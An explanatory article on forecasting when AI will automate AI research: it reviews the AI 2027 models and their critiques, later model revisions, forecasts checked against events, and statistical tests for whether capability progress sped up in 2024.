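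This is a reasonable argument for an infinite horizon at some point, but it gives little indication of when the doublings start to get shorter and no support for a constant 10% reduction per doubling from 15 minutes onwards. The AI 2027 team acknowledges that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland also tried to estimate the relative difficulty of doublings without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. He got a reduction of about 7% per doubling when comparing hours with weeks, and about 30% when comparing weeks with years. His own intuition therefore implies that the acceleration mostly starts with tasks of weeks to months, and that the curve is too steep before that. Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's tasks also gives no sign that doublings get easier between 30 minutes and the longest tasks in the suite.

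The past data can't settle the matter either. METR's graph had eleven points in 2025. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them, both faster than exponential, and could barely tell the fits apart. One was AI 2027's own type of curve, with r at 8.4%, and it reached infinity by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months on the same date. He then drew six more curves that could be defended by discounting one data point or another, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on its own blog. Both sides agree that the weight on the superexponential curve comes from conceptual argument and judgement, and that the recent speed-up in the data is weak evidence for that curve.

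### The speed-up from AI-assisted research

The waits so far are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and a second part of the simulation converts them into calendar time. As AI gets better at coding, it helps researchers find better algorithms, so a calendar month delivers more than a month's progress. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, and in their model AI's help with research speeds up only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's median case, the multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives.

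The code raises the multiplier by equal ratios along the way. At a fraction x of the distance,

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

and the overall pace is the average of this and 1. Halfway there the multiplier is 3.06, so AI progress as a whole runs at about twice its 2024 pace. Averaged over the whole path, the wait in calendar months is 52% of the wait at the 2024 pace. Lifland's 37 months plus 4 for speed and cost becomes about 21 in the superexponential case, and his 77 months becomes about 40 in the exponential one. These results are close to the project's own runs with median inputs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the successor model, gives those as January 2027 and September 2028.

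The forecasters used "exponential" to mean exponential in effective compute, but the runs with that label aren't exponential in calendar time. titotal thought the label misleading, and the forecasters added a note to the write-up.

titotal also ran the formula backwards. A sensible model of AI assistance should give roughly no speed-up in the years before useful AI assistants existed. Instead the multiplier fell well below 1, which implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess, in the same write-up, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them.

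The cause turned out to be a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which gives

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

This version never falls below 1, however far back it is extended, and its value at the halfway point is 1.87 instead of 3.06. The same averaging then gives a wait of 65% instead of 52%. The AI Futures Project found that the fix alone moved the first method's median nine months later, and it paid titotal $500.

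With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve also matches past time horizons much better, while the exponential one matches the earliest systems worse. Lifland says the good match is partly luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. The match therefore shouldn't count for much. The corrected formula also rests on the intuition that going from an X% speed-up to 2X% is about equally hard for every X. The project had no measured speed-ups to compare the formula with, so it used the average of six people's guesses, including those of Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo.

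The April model also had a larger fault, which titotal hadn't identified. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled software researchers' output, the rate of software progress would permanently double too. In practice ideas get harder to find, so the same effort yields less and less progress. Prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland built diminishing returns into the May revision, which moved the first method's median 13 months later. All the corrections together moved that median by more than two years, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

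### Benchmarks and gaps

When critics attacked the time-horizon method, the forecasters replied that they preferred their second method. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of realistic AI research engineering tasks. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. The method estimates when AI will saturate the benchmark, then adds the time needed to cross each of seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made separate estimates.

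| Gap, in months at the 2024 pace | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

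The ranges around these medians are very wide. Lifland's 80% range for feedback is 0.8 to 45 months, and his method for getting it is typical. He multiplied three guesses: how much time it would add if AI could no longer try many solutions and keep the best one, how much harder truly vague tasks are, and how much of the gap earlier progress would already have closed. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to do the multiplication and kept the result because it seemed about right to him.

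A list of gaps can also be incomplete. In *comments on ai 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one side objects that people are poor at judging which abilities a task requires, so new gaps appear once AI has crossed the old ones. The other side answers that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding than these milestones are, but grants that past misjudgments, such as the belief that chess would require general intelligence, are a reason for caution. The last row of the table allows for this problem. FutureSearch made that allowance nearly three times as large as Lifland did, and the data don't show whose estimate is closer.

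The benchmark half of the method is weaker still. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores, assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, and predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark in 2026. They wrote that changing the ceiling hardly mattered, but they had only tried ceilings well above 1.5. As titotal pointed out, AI would never saturate the benchmark if the ceiling were 1.4. When he estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that AI was already close to it, which he didn't believe either.

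titotal then found that the code never used the fit. Each forecaster typed in a range of saturation dates by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026, and both were wider than the fitted range of about a year. titotal at first accused the write-up of leaving these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised. He maintained that a reader would still think the fitted curve fed the simulation. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their judgement, and that two people with different dates obviously couldn't both have copied them from one fit. They clarified the text. On the larger question they gave way, agreeing that the RE-Bench part basically had no point and was partly a product of time pressure.

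The method also shortened the doubling time in every run, including those labelled exponential, to a median of about three months by the date of saturation. The forecasters conceded that this wasn't ideal but thought it made little difference.

Another mismatch was on the *AI 2027* website, which reached a much larger audience than the code. The site showed a curve of rising time horizons in which each doubling was meant to be 15% easier than the last, while the simulation used 10%. The curve hadn't come from the simulation, and the team later found that, because of another bug, it didn't follow the 15% rule either. They had meanwhile added newer systems to the graph and shared it as weak evidence for their forecast. They apologised for the errors and noted that the simulation's typical run had lower horizons in 2025 than the published curve, so plotting that run would have made the new systems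 look like stronger support. That seems correct, but comparing new systems with the published curve can't test the simulation, because the simulation didn't produce that curve.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

A disagreement about what such a model is for underlies the technical dispute. titotal objects to people treating "shoddy toy models" as rigorous research and basing life decisions on them, though he doesn't object to toy models as an exercise. He thinks a model deserves that kind of trust only if it has a strong conceptual basis or has been checked against data, and that this one met neither condition. He declined to offer his own forecast and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

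The AI Futures Project answered that people can't avoid acting on some view of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school gives up a lot now for a return over decades, and ignoring AI in that decision assumes it is far off. The project argued that the alternative to a model is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Even a plan meant to be robust to uncertainty needs a view on timing, because it matters greatly whether the uncertainty covers the next ten years or the next thousand.

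The episode supports the project on this point. Because the code was public, titotal could find the interpolation bug and Lifland could then work out that it shifted the forecast by nine months, which would be impossible with a hunch. But this is an argument for publishing the model, and titotal mostly objected to how much confidence the presentation invited. Readers in April 2025 saw smooth probability curves and a section on fitting benchmark data. The plain statement that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" was added only in December.

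### The rebuilt model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single simulation, which doesn't use RE-Bench and combines the separate gaps into one optional gap. The first milestone is now the Automated Coder, which can replace a project's entire coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times faster. The simulation then models progress to the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and then to superintelligence.

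The main structural change is in how research turns into progress. The new model tracks human labour, AI labour and experiment compute, which together produce better software with diminishing returns. Software efficiency times training compute gives effective compute, which determines the time horizon. Growth in compute and staff can slow down, and a company with unlimited coders can still run short of compute for experiments.

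With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth in both models, the AI Futures Project finds that the superhuman coder arrives about five years later in its new model than in the April simulation. About two of those years come from a smaller speed-up before coding is fully automated, because the new model includes diminishing returns to software research and a lower estimate of how much AI systems short of a superhuman coder help. The interpolation bug explains about half of the drop in that estimate, and a less optimistic interpolation method explains the rest. Slower growth in compute and labour adds one year, the need for experiment compute adds another, and revised estimates of other inputs add the last. Most of the change therefore comes from parts of the old model that titotal and Johnson had criticised, or from factors it had left out.

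The simulation also now starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its path with what happened, and a web page lets users change the inputs. These changes address the complaints about past data and hidden behaviour.

The new model keeps the superexponential curve almost unchanged. Each doubling of the horizon still needs a constant fraction of the effective compute that the previous one needed, but the median fraction is now 0.92 instead of 0.9. These requirements form a geometric series with a finite sum, so the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the first doubling's requirement, up from 10 times. Lifland tried other functions that might fit his intuitions better and found none as simple. The fraction is at least an uncertain input now, and a user can set it to 1 for exponential growth. When Kokotajlo did this with his other settings unchanged, it delayed his forecast for the Automated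 Coder by five years, to 2034. Combining exponential growth with the faster doubling time seen since 2024 brought the forecast back to 2030.

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, thinks the model depends on this fraction far too much. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he suspects that time horizons are too loosely defined to pin down its value. He cut the model's 33 parameters to 8 and left out time horizons altogether. What remains is mostly two equations:

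rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 99% of them, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. The exponent α keeps the benefit small. Over the range of α that Kwa uses, 100 times the labour multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5. The exponent β makes further improvements harder as software gets better. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, σ is the sigmoid (S-shaped) function, and v sets how quickly automation increases with capability.

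In Kwa's version, capability can grow superexponentially only if the inputs do, and AI never reaches full automation. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is still 2032. Forecasts for the early 2030s therefore don't need the disputed superexponential curve, but the earliest dates from the AI Futures models depend heavily on it. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Kwa took his input ranges partly from other timelines models and partly from asking around. One range assumes that AI could already do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. Another is the range for v, which implies that moving from 50% to 73% automation could take 4.5 to 67 times more effective compute.

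Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but concluded that he probably couldn't. AI did very little AI research before 2025, so the years with good records contain almost none of the feedback that his model and the AI Futures simulations describe.

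## How have trend lines, simulations and expert panels done against events?

The big milestones are still ahead, but forecasters have made smaller predictions, such as a benchmark score by December or a company's revenue by the end of the year, and many of these can now be checked. The table gives a selection, in which "too slow" means that progress was faster than forecast. Its panel forecasts come from the AI 2025 survey, whose respondents predicted that year's benchmark scores and company revenues, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys AI experts and superforecasters.

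| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | Start of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| AI 2025 survey: combined revenue of leading AI companies | Start of 2025 | About twice the forecast | Too slow |
| AI 2027: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI 2027: leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | April 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 | Too fast |
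| AI 2027: leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | April 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| METR's trends: 50% horizon of 6.9 to 9.4 hours on 5 February 2026 | January 2026 | 12.0 hours | Too slow |
| FRI panel: best 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too slow |
| FRI panel: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 2026 | 33% | Too slow |
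| AI Futures Model: under 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress at least 1.7x in November 2026 | August 2026 | Estimated at 1.7x | Too slow |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix real software bugs, and LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming contests. The capability forecasts overestimated progress for 2025 and underestimated it for 2026, so a forecaster who lowered expectations after the 2025 misses would have done worse the next year.

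### METR's trend and the next system

Extending METR's January 2026 fits to the next major release, Claude Opus 4.6, gives a quick test of them. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, a fit with a doubling time of D days predicts 320 × 2^(73/D) minutes for Opus 4.6.

| Fit begins | Doubling time | Predicted horizon | How early Opus 4.6 came |
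|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 9.4 hours | 1 month |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 7.9 hours | 2.6 months |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.9 hours | 5 months |

METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, so all three fits were too slow, and the one from 2024 came closest. This comparison slightly understates their errors, because the predictions start from a 320-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 that predates the software fix METR described in March, while the Opus 4.6 figure came after it. Using the corrected Opus 4.5 horizon of about 4.9 hours lowers the three predictions to 8.7, 7.2 and 6.3 hours.

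Still, one release isn't enough to establish whether progress has sped up or which fit is right. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was near the top of METR's 95% interval, at 729 minutes, even the slowest fit would predict almost 16 hours for Opus 4.6. The top of that interval is 4.3 times the bottom, a much wider gap than the factor of 1.4 between the fastest and slowest predictions. Those two fits would take about 11 months to differ by a factor of 4.3, and by then both would predict horizons above 16 hours, where METR considers its task suite unreliable.

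A year earlier, the fast forecasts had failed instead. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that a system might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. None had, although he estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

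### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) rates each quantitative prediction by how fast reality moved relative to the scenario, so 0.5x means half as fast. Its main result was that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

One of the scenario's worst misses was its forecast that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best system reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest single training run.

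The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned compute. The project averaged within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%. It argued that compute shouldn't count for nearly half the grade, because the main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. That's reasonable, but a reader who disagrees can get a grade almost 20 points higher from the same data.

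METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04x the pace of a central path among the April 2025 simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. It advanced at only 0.66x the pace of the faulty curve on the *AI 2027* website, which was the one most readers saw. The simulation therefore did better on this measure than the curve.

The grade for research uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research, was poor for a different reason. Much of the apparent slowness came from a starting estimate that was too high. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The project later explained that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

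If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would stretch to about 32, and the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. The project expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly, so it adjusted its estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By July 2026 the project thought the pace was "more like 75%". In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on the metrics and the averaging. But they also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the big SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions, and they began to grade public and internal uplift separately. So it isn't clear how much of the rise from 65% comes from faster progress.

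The qualitative predictions are harder to score, and the forecasters graded themselves. They judged most of the predictions for 2025 to be on pace. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead but found a lead of two months at most. They considered the scenario's mid-2026 chapter less accurate, mainly because China had not consolidated its AI companies into a national project.

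By November 2026, the amount by which AI was speeding up AI progress had gone from behind the *AI 2027* scenario to ahead of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* had software research running 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which corresponds to about 1.45 times overall if AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, as the April 2025 simulation assumed.

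In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reaches the opposite conclusion using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implies. The 1.7x estimate is about Anthropic alone, but Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released anything as detailed. The two findings could both be right, since a company can get faster overall while its AI systems still fail on long, messy tasks. Whether the scenario is ahead or behind may therefore depend on the company and the measure.

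### How the forecasters' dates moved

Press accounts of the AI Futures Project's changing dates have often compared different statistics. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) listed newspapers that had compared its old most likely year, 2027, with its new medians. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. The table gives only medians, including the authors' adjustments to the model's output, with the milestone for each. TED-AI, or top-expert-dominating AI, means a system that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

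| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

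*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the rebuilt simulation, attributes that year's shift to later forecast dates more to better modelling of AI-assisted research than to new evidence.

New data had a larger effect in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that METR's new task suite and newly measured systems led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. He therefore counted Opus 4.6 twice, as a data point on the trend and as a reason to lower the required horizon.

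An August update added two more methods for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates company revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. On those estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

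Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. However, he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards inputs that confirmed their views. They said that their dates were slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they moved their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

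### What the 4% refers to

According to the AI Futures Project's post, its model, run with Kokotajlo's inputs in August, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026. That figure didn't include Kokotajlo's personal adjustments. It came from the most aggressive of the project's distributions, so the others gave the event an even lower chance. Mowshowitz described the result more broadly in November, reporting that AI progress had accelerated in ways to which Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance.

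The 1.7x figure comes from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2x and 2.4x. Outsiders can't narrow that range because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

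If 1.7x is about right, it is strong evidence against the August model. A rival model that gave the same event a 40% chance would become ten times more credible relative to one that gave it 4%. The August model may have been fine if the true figure is closer to 1.2x.

Lifland and colleagues accepted METR's figure and kept only the simulated futures that matched it. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027, three months after they published. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the median moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than in most of the futures they had kept. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

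The February date deserves little weight on its own. It comes from the few runs where the combined inputs produced a result the forecasters had thought very unlikely, and they say the model went wrong somewhere. They looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

### Good updating or an unstable model?

Forecasts should change when evidence arrives, but calibration limits how often they should change by a lot. If a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance each and stays well calibrated while updating, at most a fifth of those forecasts should ever climb to 50%. This is because half of the events that reach 50% must happen, and only a tenth of all the events do.

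In December 2025 Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, so his chance for one by the end of 2027 can't have been much above 10%. Eleven months later he thought a superhuman AI researcher was more likely than not by that date. Part of the rise may come from a change in the question, since the forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development and the earlier ones were unclear about this. A well-calibrated forecaster would see a rise this large in perhaps one case in five, so this one doesn't prove that anything is wrong with his forecasting.

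These swings also fell within Lifland's stated uncertainty. In December 2025, his 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Readers who took the range seriously had no reason to be shocked in November, though the median alone would have misled them.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks much of it was overdue. He asks whether the forecasters needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Days earlier, he had pointed out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report. The report surprised others too, and Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz also questions how sensitive the forecasters' dates are to a few points on one graph, and he puts the chance of a superhuman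 AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The record of manual adjustments supports the criticism. In April 2025 Lifland moved his superhuman-coder date from the model's December 2028 to 2030, to allow for unknown errors. By December he thought 2030 looked more accurate and was glad he had made the change, but no milestone had arrived to confirm it, and he was only comparing one forecast with another. He then made the same kind of adjustment to the new model, moving the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and in November he concluded that progress was running faster than even the unadjusted model had forecast.

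Kokotajlo revised his forecasts in the opposite direction. His median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. At the end of 2025, his intuition was that an Automated Coder was less than five years away. The simulation model gave a later date, and he mostly went with the model. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, his intuition will have been more accurate than the model.

The April revision looks like an ordinary update on new data, though it relied heavily on one system. The other two revisions are more informative about the model. In 2025, a change in the model's structure moved the dates by years, and in 2026 the forecasters set aside much of its output because of one report. Stability in the model's median between two updates is therefore not evidence that the median is accurate.

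### Panels and crowds

Panels have also both underestimated and overestimated progress. When Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, he wrote that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey overestimated the SWE-bench score and underestimated revenue by about half.

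In its review of the 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI argues that the overshoot shouldn't change the views of forecasters as a whole by much, though some individuals should change theirs. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on benchmarks such as the mathematics test FrontierMath, so for them a low score is evidence against an early date. Others expect human-level AI late because they doubt that benchmarks reflect useful ability, and predicting the scores correctly doesn't test that doubt.

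The FRI panel's forecasts for 2026 were too low. Its median for the best 80% time horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but METR's chart already showed 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. That forecast implies only 18 more minutes of growth in almost eight months, whereas the horizon would pass seven hours in that time at the slowest of METR's fitted rates. The panel also expected 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. The best result is 33%, though the two figures may refer to different sets of problems. FRI concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

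Experts' forecasts for distant AI milestones have moved earlier, but the wording of the question can shift them by a similar amount. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND, notes that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys of AI researchers, to 2047. Rewording the question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

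Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, have moved first earlier and then later. Sarma and colleagues report that the crowd's estimate for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or around 2030. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. Rounding may explain some of that delay, but the crowd had not followed the AI Futures forecasters, who moved to earlier dates that spring.

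The AI Futures Project's best guess is that trend extrapolation has a better track record than intuition alone. It points to Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 used trends in computing power to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Moravec's first prediction failed and the others haven't come due, so they can't establish that trend extrapolation is better. Sarma and colleagues find that too few AGI forecasts across the field have resolved to calibrate any forecaster.

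Anthropic has given one of the earliest dates, predicting powerful AI by early 2027. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of this at around 6%. The analysis gave Anthropic some credit for making the prediction, but said that it would have been better with a more precise definition and intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

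## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, and could forecasters have detected it?

Fitting METR's trend from 2024 instead of 2019 brings the work-month forecast forward by nearly a year and a half. Starting in 2024 is the right choice if the pace of progress really changed that year, but otherwise the faster trend may only reflect a chance run of strong releases.

### How to test for a break

The basic test compares two descriptions of the same series. One is a straight line, y = a + b × t, where t is time and y is a capability score or the logarithm of a time horizon. The other lets the slope change once, at a date τ:

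y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until τ. After that it adds c to the slope, so the line bends without a gap.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is just a bent line with c equal to zero. Statisticians therefore charge for extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × log(RSS / n) + k × log(n)

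Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the line. A lower score is better. With 17 data points, each parameter adds 2.8 to the score. A bend adds two parameters, c and τ, so it has to lower the first term by at least 5.7 to improve the score. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works the same way but adds 2 per parameter, however many data points there are.

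The choice of date can also invalidate a test for a break. The Chow test, published by the economist Gregory Chow in 1960, compares the coefficients fitted before and after a given date and gives the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing changed. That probability is valid only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the data. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the best one will often find statistically significant breaks in series that have none. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

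Econometricians have since worked out stricter thresholds for breaks whose dates are found by searching. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended them to several breaks at unknown dates. Their thresholds are approximations that work best for long series, but AI forecasters usually have only one or two dozen data points.

### The bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the bent-line test to Epoch's own index, the ECI. The analysis covers 149 systems from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. The best fit among 5,000 candidate dates puts the bend at 8 April 2024. The record score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

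Adding the bend lowers the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0 and the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are nearly six times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. That is decent evidence, but it is weakened by the fact that the date of the bend, 8 April 2024, was found by a search. If the date had been chosen in advance, an ordinary test of the change in slope would give a p-value of about 0.7%. The BIC calculation treats the date as one ordinary parameter. If the search warranted the penalty for just one more, the BIC difference would shrink from 3.4 to 0.6, which is close to a tie.

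Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. Those percentages are probably slightly too high, because each resample repeats some points and both criteria are calculated as if the repeats were new data. The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence, with a 90% interval from 1.3x to 3.1x.

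The slope before the bend depends on very few systems. Only six of the 17 records came before April 2024, and four of those date from between December 2021 and March 2022. Few benchmark results exist for systems that old, so their scores have wide error bars. Leaving out the systems from before 2023 reportedly doesn't change the conclusion much.

The estimated date of the speed-up also doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, which is the arrival of reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated date and outside its 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024.

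The shape of the fitted line may explain the mismatch. Suppose reasoning models brought a sudden jump in the score as well as a faster pace. A line that has to bend without a gap can only reach the higher level by starting to climb early. It starts early by

lead = size of jump / (new slope − old slope)

The two slopes differ by 7.1 points a year, so a jump of 3 points in September would make the bend appear to be in April. So a precise break date from this kind of fit is poor evidence about what caused the break.

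### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) drops the requirement that the segments meet and judges curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. It covers four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks (including MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock AIME competition), and a measure from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a system gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

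For each measure the researchers fitted eight curves, in which t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint | BIC decides whether there is a break |
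| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c × ln t) | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Pace rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

For time horizons, these curves describe the logarithm of the horizon, so "constant pace" means a constant doubling time, and the exponential curve means the doubling rate grows exponentially.

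The test uses an expanding window. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from later scores. They then added the next observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this until no data remained. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. They calculated errors for predictions several different lengths of time ahead, but chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. A longer period would be closer to real forecasting, but there isn't enough data for it.

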